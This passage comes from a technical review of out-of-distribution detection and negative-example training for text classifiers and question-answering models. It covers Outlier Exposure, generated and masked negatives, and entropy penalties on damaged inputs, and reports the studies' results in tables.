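Their image results also show that varied outliers can help little with inputs close to the task. Training with them raised the average AUROC of a classifier of 365 kinds of scene from 66.5% to 90.6% over eight test sources, but only from 61.5% to 63.1% on photographs of 69 other kinds of scene. None of the ten text sources provided a comparable test, with examples of new classes drawn from the same source as the training data.

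Hendrycks and colleagues found a reject class less effective than the confidence loss, whereas Gupta and colleagues found it more effective than the entropy term. The results may differ because Gupta and colleagues trained and tested on the same nine transformations, which a single reject class can probably cover, while Hendrycks and colleagues tested on negatives from sources the model had never seen.

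They also measured calibration on an equal mix of valid images and outliers, counting every answer to an outlier as wrong. Unlike ordinary calibration error, this measure covers inputs without a label. After temperature scaling, a classifier of house numbers had a root-mean-square calibration error of 22.3%, which Outlier Exposure reduced to 4.8%. On photographs in 100 categories, the error fell from 14.7% to 8.2%.

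### Training a generator to find the boundary

Lee and colleagues, who had shown that negatives near the training data protect a classifier better than distant ones, built a network to produce such negatives. They started from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Lee and colleagues added the classifier's uncertainty to the generator's loss:

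generator loss = average over z of [β × KL(u‖p(·|G(z))) + log(1 − D(G(z)))]

As before, u stands for equal probabilities, p for the classifier's output, and β for the weight of the first term. The first term is small when the classifier is uncertain about the generated image, and the second is small when the discriminator classifies the image as real. With only the first term, the generator could produce any noise far from the training data that leaves the classifier uncertain, while with only the second it would imitate the training data. Together, the terms push it towards the edge of the training data, where images still look plausible but belong to no class.

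In each round of training, the discriminator learns to separate real from generated images, the generator takes a step to reduce its loss, and the classifier then trains with the confidence loss, using the generated images as negatives. At a threshold that kept 95% of valid images, a house-number classifier detected 98.9% of photographs from an unfamiliar scene collection, up from 46.3%. For a classifier of colour photographs, the figure rose from 14.0% to 39.1%.

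However, the generator is difficult to control. When Lee and colleagues trained it on handwritten digits, some of its outputs still looked like digits, and using those as negatives would lower the classifier's confidence on inputs it should classify. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports that the generated samples covered only part of the boundary even after much tuning. The loss favours samples in uncertain regions but does not require them to surround the training data.

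Lee and colleagues tuned their settings with 1,000 images from each test source. Hendrycks and colleagues reran the published code with one fixed configuration for all sources. On photographs in ten categories, the GAN generator raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning the same network with real web images raised it to 97.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues did not make this comparison on text because GANs of this type cannot generate text reliably.

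### Generating requests to a voice assistant

Text is harder to generate this way because a sentence is made of separate words. A generator learns from small changes to its output, but there are no small changes between "phone" and "email". Zheng and colleagues therefore had the generator produce numerical codes instead of words. One network compressed each real request into a code, and another turned codes back into words. The generator learned to produce new codes that a discriminator could not distinguish from those of real requests.

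An auxiliary classifier then read the decoded requests, and the generator was rewarded when this classifier's output had high entropy. To let the training signal pass through the choice of words, Zheng and colleagues fed the classifier an average of word vectors at each position, weighted by the decoder's probabilities. They gradually sharpened these probabilities until the average was close to a single word's vector. Finally, they trained the actual classifier, applying the entropy term to the generated requests.

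They tested the method on CLINC150, a dataset of English requests for 150 purposes, and on Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. For Bixby, they removed 310 of the 1,310 request types from the training data and used them as outliers that closely resemble valid requests. A separate test used small talk and nonsense from real users. The table shows AUROC.

| Negatives for the entropy term | CLINC150, unsupported requests | Bixby, unsupported requests | Bixby, small talk and nonsense |
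|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 72.7% | 88.4% |
| Valid requests with about half the words replaced at random | 94.0% | 73.2% | 96.3% |
| Generated requests | 95.4% | 73.8% | 98.5% |
| Generated requests, with unlabelled data for the generator | 95.8% | 75.9% | 98.6% |
| The unlabelled data itself | 93.5% | 33.7% | 92.8% |

Random word replacement gave most of the improvement on small talk and nonsense, and the generator added a little more. On unsupported Bixby requests, which resemble the Bluetooth example, generated negatives raised AUROC by only about one percentage point. Zheng and colleagues gained another two points by also training the generator on unlabelled user logs, which probably contained some unsupported requests.

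Using the logs directly as negatives made detection of unsupported requests much worse than guessing. Many of the logged requests were valid, so the classifier learned to assign low confidence to inputs like its own training examples.

The generator's output partly explains the modest result. Zheng and colleagues describe its requests as grammatical combinations of familiar phrases, but the examples they print include "How can make my phone get" and "I'd like to include the email my my dinner", which resemble scrambled text. Another, "What meetings can I schedule there", is close to a request that a calendar function could handle. Only the auxiliary classifier checks whether a request should get a label, and it has the same design as the classifier whose confidence needs correcting.

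### Masking the words that reveal the class

In *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) create negatives from real sentences without a generator. They mask the words that receive the most attention from a trained RoBERTa model, whereas Feng and colleagues deleted the words that mattered least. They keep masking words until the sentence's internal representation is farther from every class than those of the training examples. During training, they fill the gaps with random words.

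They measure how far a sentence lies from the classes by its Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = minimum over classes k of (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)

Here h(x) is the model's representation of the sentence, μ_k is the average representation of class k, and Σ describes how representations vary within classes. A deviation counts more in directions where the training data vary little.

Kim and colleagues then retrained the model with a contrastive loss, which draws representations of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. They treated the masked sentences as one extra class, and compared this with the same kind of loss without them. All the AUROCs in the table use the Mahalanobis distance as the detection score.

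| Training data | Outliers | Ordinary training | Contrastive loss alone | Contrastive loss and negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, reduced training set | Unsupported requests | 96.8% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp reviews | 64.6% | 90.2% | 92.8% |
| Yelp reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 91.0% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | 79.8% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
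| IMDB film reviews | Edited IMDB reviews | 60.5% | 60.5% | 61.2% |

The contrastive loss accounts for most of the improvement on reviews, and the negatives add between 0.1 and 2.6 percentage points across the five tests. The negatives can have a larger effect at a fixed threshold. At a threshold that kept 95% of valid reviews, the SST-2 classifier accepted 60% of Yelp reviews without the negatives and 37% with them.

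Kim and colleagues also tried a penalty that pulls predictions on the masked sentences towards equal probabilities. As printed, it minimises KL(p‖u), so it is equivalent to the entropy term. It reached 85.7% on SST-2, compared with 92.8% for the contrastive loss. They suggest it does worse because it does not directly constrain the model's internal representations, on which the distance depends.

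The poor result on edited IMDB reviews may not be a failure. People had rewritten these reviews to reverse their sentiment, so each one still has a correct label, and a sentiment classifier need not reject it. The news categories are a fairer test because none of the classifier's five labels fits the outliers, and there the negatives added 1.6 points.

The amount of masking also matters. When Kim and colleagues kept masking past the stopping point, the negatives moved farther from the training data and detection got worse. Even at the stopping point, the masked SST-2 sentences were farther from the training data than real Yelp reviews were, so masking does not always produce the closest possible negatives.

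### Negatives written by a language model

A large language model can write fluent negatives when prompted. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to generate them in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025). They distinguished between far outliers, which come from a different domain than the task's data, and near outliers, which come from the same domain but belong to other classes.

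To generate far outliers such as mathematics problems, the researchers first asked the model for ten varied questions. In a later prompt, they gave it some of these as examples and asked for new questions with solutions. For near outliers, they used a single prompt, which included real examples from the task's data and a request for related text of another kind, such as film reviews or subtly toxic statements about minority groups. They then removed invalid, repetitive and overly long or short outputs.

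They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 2, with a reject class for these negatives. One task was to detect toxic comments on news sites, in the Civil Comments dataset. The other was to detect harmful chatbot answers about non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, from the BeaverTails dataset. The table shows the percentage of outliers each model accepted at a threshold that kept 95% of valid inputs. The last column is for models trained on real outliers from the same dataset as the test.

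| Task | Outliers | Confidence alone | Synthetic negatives | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Mathematics problems | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Programming problems | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.3 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| | Statements about minority groups (ToxiGen) | 92.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Harmful answers | Mathematics problems | 91.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| | Programming problems | 98.6 | 0 | 0 |
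| | Answers about sex, drugs and weapons | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| | Discriminatory and hateful answers | 93.4 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

Synthetic negatives matched real ones on far outliers but did worse on all four sets of near outliers. On answers about sex, drugs and weapons, the model accepted more than half of the outliers, and its accuracy on valid inputs was 68.9%, compared with 83.5% for a classifier without a reject class. A separate detector avoids this loss of accuracy because it leaves the original classifier unchanged. On the toxicity task, the detector accepted 8.1% of the film reviews and 14.5% of the ToxiGen statements, about the same as the combined model.

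The quality of the model that wrote the negative examples mattered mainly for near outliers. With negatives from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the toxicity model still accepted no mathematics problems, but accepted 13.6% of film reviews and 18.8% of ToxiGen statements.

These experiments make detection easier than it would be in practice, because the prompts describe the test outliers. For the test on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the prompt specifies GSM8K's own format, in which worked solutions end with the answer after four hash signs. A developer who does not know what outliers to expect cannot write such a prompt. Abbas and colleagues found some evidence of transfer, as a model trained on synthetic mathematics problems and synthetic ToxiGen statements also rejected every programming problem in the test. But programming and mathematics problems are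 both far from news comments, so this does not show transfer to unfamiliar near outliers.

It is also unclear whether some of the near outliers should count as outliers, since "toxic" is a correct label for a hateful ToxiGen statement. Abbas and colleagues examined 145 ToxiGen statements that their model had failed to reject. The model had labelled 86 of them toxic, 77 correctly, and 59 non-toxic, 34 correctly. It had therefore classified 111 of the 145 correctly, although failing to reject them was counted as an error.

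They also applied the method to a reward model, a program that scores chatbot answers according to human preferences and is used to train other models. The reward model picked the better answer in 98% of comparisons on conversation but only 58% on mathematics and programming. The researchers added a small detector so that developers could discard scores on subjects where the model is inaccurate. The detector was 94.8% accurate when trained on synthetic negatives and 95.2% accurate when trained on real ones.

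A method can detect more outliers and still leave more errors. In another test, the researchers mixed valid harm-detection examples with answers about sex, drugs and weapons, then discarded the 20% of inputs that seemed least trustworthy. The synthetic method removed 44% of the outliers and plain confidence only 27%, yet discarding by confidence led to slightly fewer errors overall because it removed many valid inputs on which the classifier was uncertain.

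### Detection without negatives

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, argue that detecting text from another domain requires neither negative examples nor a classifier trained on the task. They passed the task's training examples through a pretrained RoBERTa model and measured each new text's distance from them, using either the Mahalanobis distance or the distance to nearby training examples. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance in the pretrained model with the same distance after ordinary fine-tuning on the task.

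| Training data | Outliers | AUROC, pretrained model | AUROC, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Inference sentences (RTE) | 100% | 94.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB film reviews | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| Some news categories | Other news categories | 55.0% | 87.7% |

A pretrained model groups texts by domain, so newsgroup posts form one cluster and inference sentences another. Fine-tuning splits the task's cluster into separate classes, and texts from other domains can end up in the spaces between them. Detection of these texts therefore got worse as fine-tuning continued. A developer can avoid this by keeping an unmodified copy of the pretrained model as the detector and using the fine-tuned one only for classification.

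Distance-based detection is a strong argument against collecting or generating negatives when the outliers come from a different domain. With newsgroup posts as the training data and IMDB reviews as the outliers, the recurrent network of Hendrycks and colleagues reached an AUROC of 93.5% after Outlier Exposure, while distances in RoBERTa reached 99.0%. The networks differ, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods, but a developer who already has a pretrained model can use distances, which are simpler. Abbas and colleagues did not include a distance-based detector among their baselines, and one would probably separate mathematics problems from news comments without any synthetic data.

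Distance scores need extensive pretraining to work well. Zheng and colleagues tried the Mahalanobis distance with a small convolutional network whose only pretrained part was its word vectors. The distance scored 73.9% on Bixby small talk and nonsense, compared with 88.4% for plain confidence.

The method fails when the outliers come from the same domain as the training data. On unfamiliar news categories, the Mahalanobis distance in the pretrained model was barely better than guessing, while the distance to nearby examples reached 81.6%. After fine-tuning, the two distances reached 87.7% and 92.5% respectively, because the model had learned which differences between news stories matter for the labels.

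The method also has the opposite weakness: it can reject inputs to which the classifier's labels apply. IMDB and SST-2 both contain positive and negative film reviews, yet the pretrained model separated them almost perfectly, probably by length and style. As a filter in front of an IMDB classifier, it would reject nearly every SST-2 review. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach abstains on all out-of-distribution data and is therefore more conservative than one that tries to answer wherever it can do so accurately.

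They tested only real text, so it is unknown whether these distances would detect a scrambled review, which has the same topic and vocabulary as a valid one. No general-purpose representation can be enough for the Bluetooth request, because whether it should get a label depends on the phone's hardware. The developer has to supply that information, for example through negative examples.

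## Does doubt about nonsense make a model more robust on real text?

Film review classifiers rarely receive alphabetically sorted reviews, so the ability to reject them has limited value in itself. The larger hope is that training on such inputs also improves a model's answers to real text. If a model still answers a question correctly after the words of the passage are shuffled, it must be relying on something other than word order, perhaps on words that the question and the passage share. The argument is that training the model to be uncertain about the shuffled passage will force it to use word order to stay confident about the intact one. A model that uses the same information as people should then cope better with text from new sources and be harder to mislead.

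Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested this argument on question answering. They express it as a difference between two probabilities:

d = p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|x̃)

Here ŷ is the model's answer to the intact input x, and x̃ is the same input damaged to remove one type of information. They treat a large d as a sign that the removed information helps cause the answer. Ordinary training raises the probability of ŷ given x, and the entropy term lowers its probability given x̃, so d should grow.

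But a model can also increase d just by learning to recognise damage. Let p_old be the output of a model that relies entirely on shared words, and let r(x) be a damage detector that equals 1 for intact inputs and 0 for damaged ones. Consider the combination

p_new(y|x) = r(x) × p_old(y|x) + (1 − r(x)) / K

This model is completely uncertain about every damaged input and gives the same answers as before to every intact one. Its d is large, although it still chooses answers by matching words. The formula has the same form as the ideal output that Bitterwolf and colleagues derived for the confidence loss, so a perfect learner would gain nothing on real text. Only networks that cannot separate detecting damage from choosing answers could gain anything.

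### Four ways to damage a question

Shinoda and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD and damaged the inputs in four ways:

- deleting function words such as "the" and "which"
- deleting the whole question
- shuffling the words within each sentence, except for the answer phrase
- shuffling the order of the sentences in the passage

They applied the entropy term to one kind of damage at a time and then to all four together. They chose the term's weight, λ, using the F1 score on intact SQuAD questions.

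The model chooses the start and the end of its answer from up to 384 positions each, so the entropy of each choice is at most ln 384 ≈ 5.95, and the total is at most 11.9. RoBERTa's average total on intact questions was 1.13, roughly what it would be if the model split its probability evenly between two positions for the start and two for the end.

Crowd workers also tried to answer 200 damaged questions of each kind. The table compares their F1 scores with RoBERTa's. The human score on intact questions comes from the SQuAD leaderboard.

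| Input | People | RoBERTa, ordinary training | RoBERTa, entropy term on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| Function words deleted | 28.1 | 61.0 | 19.6 |
| Question deleted | 0.1 | 11.3 | 8.9 |
| Words shuffled | 10.8 | 29.3 | 9.7 |
| Sentences shuffled | 53.2 | 87.3 | 34.8 |

RoBERTa's entropy reached the ceiling of 11.9 on all four kinds of damage, and its score on intact questions did not drop. But it now did worse than human workers when function words were missing or sentences were out of order, so the training went too far in those two cases. The workers could leave an answer blank, so their scores may understate what they could have guessed. A passage with shuffled sentences still contains the sentence with the answer, and often it still makes sense.

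BERT learned to be uncertain about the first three kinds of damage but not about shuffled sentences, where its entropy stayed at 1.47. The chosen λ of 0.01 was too weak to raise it. Across different values of λ, BERT's scores on intact and sentence-shuffled passages rose and fell together, which suggests it could not distinguish them. Shinoda and colleagues suspect this is related to BERT's pretraining, which included a task about pairs of sentences.

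### Transfer between kinds of damage

A developer cannot anticipate every kind of nonsense, so it matters whether training on one kind helps with others. The table gives RoBERTa's entropy on damaged questions. Each row shows a model trained on one kind of damage.

| Damage in training | Function words deleted | Question deleted | Words shuffled | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.17 | 8.29 | 2.76 | 1.45 |
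| Function words deleted | 11.9 | 9.05 | 11.89 | 1.44 |
| Question deleted | 2.94 | 11.9 | 2.59 | 1.42 |
| Words shuffled | 8.95 | 8.51 | 11.9 | 2.38 |
| Sentences shuffled | 2.27 | 9.08 | 11.9 | 11.9 |

Training on missing questions had no effect on the other three kinds of damaged input. Training on shuffled sentences made RoBERTa fully uncertain about shuffled words, but training on shuffled words had little effect on shuffled sentences. In both models, training on either missing function words or shuffled words helped with the other. This may be because both kinds of damage put words next to unusual neighbours, as in "NFL team represented AFC Super Bowl 50?".

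Gupta and colleagues also found that training on deletions carried over to shuffled text, but training on shuffled text did not carry over to deletions. Their deletions removed the half of the words that mattered least to the model, which may leave fewer signs of damage than removing every "the" and "of". They also measured detection with a reject class instead of entropy, so the two results do not contradict each other.

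Transfer is hard to predict even between similar-looking kinds of damage. Gupta and colleagues trained one model to reject sentences whose unimportant half had been replaced with random words. It caught 87% of reversed sentences but only 49% of shuffled ones, although both kinds only reorder the words. Training on several kinds of damage at once, as both studies did, solves the problem for those kinds but doesn't guarantee that the model will reject others.

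### New sources and misleading sentences

Shinoda and colleagues then tested the same models on intact questions from five other datasets. SearchQA pairs quiz-show questions with snippets from the web, and TriviaQA does the same with trivia questions. Natural Questions and HotpotQA use Wikipedia, and NewsQA uses news articles. They also tested the models on AddSent, an adversarial attack that adds a false sentence to a SQuAD passage to distract the model. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores, averaged over three training runs.

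| Damage in training | SearchQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 62.6 |
| Function words deleted | 26.8 | 61.4 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| Question deleted | 31.5 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 62.8 | 61.9 |
| Words shuffled | 23.6 | 57.0 | 66.7 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| Sentences shuffled | 28.6 | 17.5 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
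| All four | 14.4 | 25.3 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 60.6 | 61.9 |

No version improved noticeably on any test. Most scores barely moved, but with all four kinds of damage RoBERTa lost more than half its score on SearchQA and Natural Questions. BERT's largest loss was only about three points, on Natural Questions, and its AddSent scores stayed within about a point of the original.

Shuffled sentences were enough to cause the collapse on Natural Questions. The most likely explanation is that RoBERTa came to treat intact passages from this dataset as shuffled, though this is an inference. Its F1 score on them was 17.5, almost the same as its 17.0 on SQuAD passages whose sentences had been shuffled. BERT never learned to detect shuffled sentences and did not collapse. An entropy near 11.9 on Natural Questions would support this explanation, but Shinoda and colleagues report entropy only for SQuAD.

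It is less clear what the two kinds of passage have in common. Unfamiliar subject matter is an unlikely cause, since SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia. On SearchQA, damaging words did more harm than damaging sentence order, and web snippets may look like text with missing words. But TriviaQA also uses snippets and lost only about two points.

Shuffled sentences were poor negatives, because people could still answer many of the questions. A penalty on such inputs can lower confidence on real ones, as the theory of overlapping negatives predicts. This may explain the harm, but not the lack of any benefit. Passages without a question are almost perfect negatives, since people scored 0.1 on them, yet training on them neither harmed nor helped, possibly because RoBERTa was already fairly uncertain when the question was missing.

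Shinoda and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the lack of benefit: heavily damaged inputs hardly ever occur in real data, so changing a model's response to them need not affect how it handles natural text. The collapse did not show up in the SQuAD score, which they used to choose λ, so a developer who tests only on familiar data could release a badly damaged model.

### Documents without their context

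Shinoda and colleagues found no gains, but *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) reports some in text classification, where a model may rely on a few keywords. A classifier that has learned to recognise news about the company Apple by the word "apple" will also accept "I ate an apple this morning", and may miss an article that mentions only Tim Cook.

Moon and colleagues chose as keywords the words that receive the most attention from a trained model, ten per class on average. Their method adds two terms to the ordinary loss. For the first, they hide about half of the keywords in a document and train the model to reconstruct them from the rest of the text. For the second, they keep the keywords, remove about 90% of the other words, and push the prediction towards equal probabilities. They call the second term "masked entropy regularization", but its formula is KL(u‖p), the confidence loss.

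BERT's detection improved most when a classifier of newsgroup posts had to recognise film reviews as foreign, with AUROC rising from 87.0% to 98.6%. RoBERTa and ALBERT, both variants of BERT, started higher on this test and gained only two to four points. ALBERT gained more when the foreign texts were food reviews, where its AUROC rose from 77.6% to 91.6%.

These results come from the full method, which also replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. An ablation adds the parts one at a time to separate their effects. In the table, the AUROC column is for a classifier of Amazon reviews that was trained on a quarter of the 50 product categories and had to detect reviews from the others. The remaining columns give sentiment accuracy when the training and test data come from different sources. One is the mean over six pairs of datasets, and the other is for a single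 pair, with training on food reviews and testing on IMDB film reviews.

| Training | AUROC, unknown categories | Accuracy, mean of six pairs | Accuracy, food to film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 78.5 | 82.8 | 77.3 |
| Yes-or-no outputs | 80.6 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| … with confidence loss | 82.6 | 84.7 | 82.1 |
| … with reconstruction | 83.3 | 85.4 | 79.3 |
| … with both | 85.5 | 87.5 | 85.6 |
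| … with confidence loss, random keywords | 81.5 | 85.7 | 84.6 |

The confidence loss alone raises AUROC by two points, a little less than reconstruction does, and using both gives roughly the sum of the two gains. On new sources, it raises the accuracy of the version with yes-or-no outputs by more than three points on average, though much of this comes from one pair, food reviews to SST-2, where accuracy rises from 64.6% to 75.8%. With the confidence loss, this version does better than ordinary BERT on three pairs and worse on three.

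The last row fits poorly with the theory behind the method. The confidence loss improved accuracy on new sources more when Moon and colleagues chose the "keywords" at random than when they used the real ones, so the improvement there did not come from leaving the most telling words in the negatives. The term may instead lower confidence on very short fragments in general, though scores vary enough between runs that the difference could be partly chance.

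Moon and colleagues also report that the method cut the drop in accuracy between food and film reviews from 19.2 to 10.9 points. Switching to yes-or-no outputs alone cut it to 12.2, but about three points of this came from lower accuracy on food reviews. With the confidence loss added, accuracy on film reviews was slightly higher, but the drop grew to 14.5 points because accuracy on food reviews recovered. Accuracy on the new source is the better measure, since a model can narrow the gap by getting worse at its original task.

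### Exaggerating what the model gets wrong

A method for images gives the clearest evidence that uncertainty on artificial inputs can improve accuracy on real ones. Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, create each negative example by changing a real image x in the direction that most increases the model's loss:

x̃ = x − α × ∂ log p(y|x)/∂x

They then add the entropy term for x̃. Adversarial training makes similar changes but keeps them small and retains the label. Here the step size α is about ten times larger, so that the result no longer resembles the original. Their workshop paper, *Maximizing Entropy on Adversarial Examples Can Improve Generalization* (2022), describes the negatives as examples "generated so they have unclear labels".

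The idea is that the change exaggerates accidental patterns. In a finite dataset, some noise happens to correlate with the labels, and a large network learns the correlation. If the altered image contains a lot of that noise and little real evidence, the network has to give the noise less weight to be uncertain about the image.

Setlur and colleagues prove that doubt about nonsense can improve robustness in a simplified linear classifier with one useful feature and many noisy ones. In a small demonstration with 20 training examples, ordinary training reached at most 70% accuracy in its first 100 steps. Adding the entropy term then raised accuracy to 100% and reduced the weight on the noise almost to zero. When the step size used to alter the examples was very small, the classifier did worse than with ordinary training. The altered examples still contained the useful feature, so the entropy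 term taught the classifier to ignore it. Shuffled sentences that still contain the answer may do similar harm.

The table gives accuracy on standard image datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 training images | 28.5 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 training images | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100, all 50,000 | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4 | 67.3 |
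| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.5 | 97.6 |

The gains are small but consistent, and tend to be larger when data are scarce. Adding the term to other techniques, such as label smoothing, improved results in 22 of 24 comparisons. The term also slowed training by up to 30%. On some benchmarks, applying label smoothing to the same altered images worked about as well, so training the model to be completely uncertain about them may not be necessary.

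The models also became more robust. Under an attack that alters each image in a single step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.0%, compared with 88.3% after ordinary training and 92.9% after adversarial training. Setlur and colleagues did not report results for attacks that search for a harmful change over many steps. On images with natural corruptions such as blur, accuracy rose by as much as 25 points for some types of corruption.

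All of these classification results are for images. A pixel can take almost any value, but a large step away from the word vector for "film" usually ends at a point that matches no word. A developer could train on such points, but the negative examples would then not be text.

Several differences probably explain why this method helped and that of Shinoda and colleagues did not. Setlur and colleagues recompute the negatives from the network's current state, so it is less likely to learn a fixed sign of damage. Shuffling by a fixed rule leaves the same signs in every example. The altered images also target whatever the network currently overuses, whereas shuffling removes what people think the model should use. Finally, the main gains are on new images from the same source as the training data, and Shinoda and colleagues saw neither gain nor loss on test data of that kind. None of the experiments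 varies one of these factors while holding the others constant.

### Questions without an answer

Fluent negatives provide a closer comparison with the SQuAD experiments. SQuAD 2.0 adds unanswerable questions that crowd workers wrote to look answerable from the passage, and a model may respond that there is no answer. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained models with and without these questions. They tested both sets of models on answerable questions from SQuAD and the five other datasets that Shinoda and colleagues used. Their attack also adds a distracting sentence to the passage. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa.

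| Test | Without unanswerable questions | With them, free to decline | With them, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, intact | 91.5 | 84.8 | 91.4 |
| SQuAD, attacked | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| Five new sources, intact | 55.5 | not reported | 57.5 |
| Five new sources, attacked | 40.8 | not reported | 45.3 |

Training on unanswerable questions made RoBERTa much less likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one under attack (8.0% of the SQuAD questions, against 24.5% without this training). It still seemed less robust at first, because it often switched from a correct answer to no answer (20.5% of questions). When the researchers did not let it decline, its next choice was often the correct answer, and it did better than the model without this training. Whether declining counts as a failure depends on the application. In a medical setting, no answer may be far better than a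 wrong one.

The apparent gain on intact questions from new sources is doubtful. It comes entirely from SearchQA, where RoBERTa's score rose from 22.8 to 33.0, but Shinoda and colleagues measured 30.7 on SearchQA without any negatives. The average on the other four datasets did not change. The gain under attack is more convincing, since RoBERTa improved on SQuAD and on four of the five new sources. Some of this gain may come from more training data, because SQuAD 2.0 adds new questions to all of the original ones.

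Tran and colleagues also found a new weakness when they added to the passage a sentence that nearly repeats the question but contains the word "not". The answer was still elsewhere in the passage, but RoBERTa's score fell from 78.1 to 21.0, mostly because it now declined to answer. Training on well-written negatives seems to have replaced one shortcut with another, in which the model finds the sentence most similar to the question and declines if that sentence does not fit.

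*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) describes a related approach for HotpotQA that penalises high confidence when the passage contains too little evidence. A more direct remedy for known attacks is to add attacked examples to the training data, and the survey reports that even a few greatly improve scores.

### Recovering the information

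A model can satisfy MASKER's entropy term just by detecting that the text is damaged, but to satisfy the reconstruction term it has to use the surrounding words to predict the hidden ones. This could explain why the reconstruction term did slightly better than the entropy term on average, though not on every pair of datasets.

Other work suggests that a model can benefit from learning to use word order. *Out of Order* reports that making RoBERTa more sensitive to word order improved its results on SQuAD 2.0 and on every GLUE task tested except film review sentiment, where word order matters less. It also cites StructBERT, whose pretraining included tasks about the order of words and sentences. This approach raised the large version of BERT's score on RTE, a small inference dataset, by 13 points, but lowered RoBERTa's by 0.9. These gains are on familiar data, so they support only part of the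 hypothesis.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) reports that training next-word prediction models on Wikipedia text with randomly inserted words improves their results on web pages and on fiction from an online forum. The models learn to predict well despite the noise, so the method is closer to data augmentation than to entropy regularisation.

### Which kinds of robustness improve?

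The answer differs for the four meanings of robustness.

| Meaning | Verdict for text | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting invalid input | Works for the kinds of damage in the training data, but is unreliable for others | Gupta and colleagues; Shinoda and colleagues |
| Detecting OOD input | Usually improves, by an amount that depends on the negatives | Two points of AUROC from the confidence loss in MASKER; much larger gains from real outliers in Outlier Exposure |
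| Accuracy on data from new sources | No dependable gain, and a risk of serious harm | Mixed results for sentiment in MASKER; collapse on two of five datasets for Shinoda and colleagues |
| Resistance to adversarial changes | No gain from damaged text; some from unanswerable questions if the model has to answer | Shinoda and colleagues; Tran and colleagues |

On Natural Questions two of these aims conflict, since a test of OOD detection would reward the same uncertainty that ruins the model's accuracy.

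## Why is a nontrivial negative example hard to construct in language?

The negative examples in these experiments had various faults. Passages with shuffled sentences often still contained the answer, shortened claims could carry valid evidence for a label, and a classifier could tell Wikipedia sentences from film reviews by their topic. A nontrivial negative example has none of these faults. It meets four conditions:

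- It deserves no label, in the judgement of a competent reader.
- It resembles real input.
- The model gives it a confident answer.
- No superficial cue, such as its length or a single word, gives it away.

Each of these conditions is easy to meet on its own. Random characters deserve no label, and every genuine review resembles real input. But a change that helps meet one condition tends to make another harder to meet.

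### How the conditions conflict

A negative example is most likely to resemble real input when it changes very little, but a small change often leaves the evidence intact. For example, Jang and Lukasiewicz deleted a word from a headline and got another valid headline. A larger change removes more evidence but also leaves more traces of the edit, and a model can learn to detect those traces instead of the absence of evidence.

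Searching for inputs that draw a confident answer causes a different problem, because the model may have good reason to be confident. Jia (2020) ran into this in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, where models had to find pairs of Quora questions that ask the same thing. Jia assumed that two questions differed unless the dataset implied otherwise. In a manual check of 50 pairs that the best model had apparently mistaken for paraphrases, only 32% were real mistakes. In the rest, the model was right and the assumed label was wrong. For a weaker model, 72% were real mistakes. All of these pairs have a correct label, but a search for meaningless inputs runs the same risk. With a better model, a larger share of the apparent errors will be inputs that deserve the label.

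A developer can avoid this by treating the model's uncertainty as a sign that an input should have no label. Lee and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both took this approach, rewarding their generators for output that a classifier was unsure about. But examples chosen this way are likely to miss the inputs that most need correcting, which are the ones the model labels confidently.

Whether a model is confident about an input also depends on the model's design and how far it has been trained. Once training succeeds, the model is no longer confident about its negatives, and a model of another design may never have been confident about them. Jia used one model to select the training pairs it was least certain about. Training on these pairs raised that model's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks true paraphrases above other pairs, from 15.4% to 32.5%. With the same pairs, the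 average precision of a model of a different design rose from 2.4% to only 8.9%.

### Why images are easier

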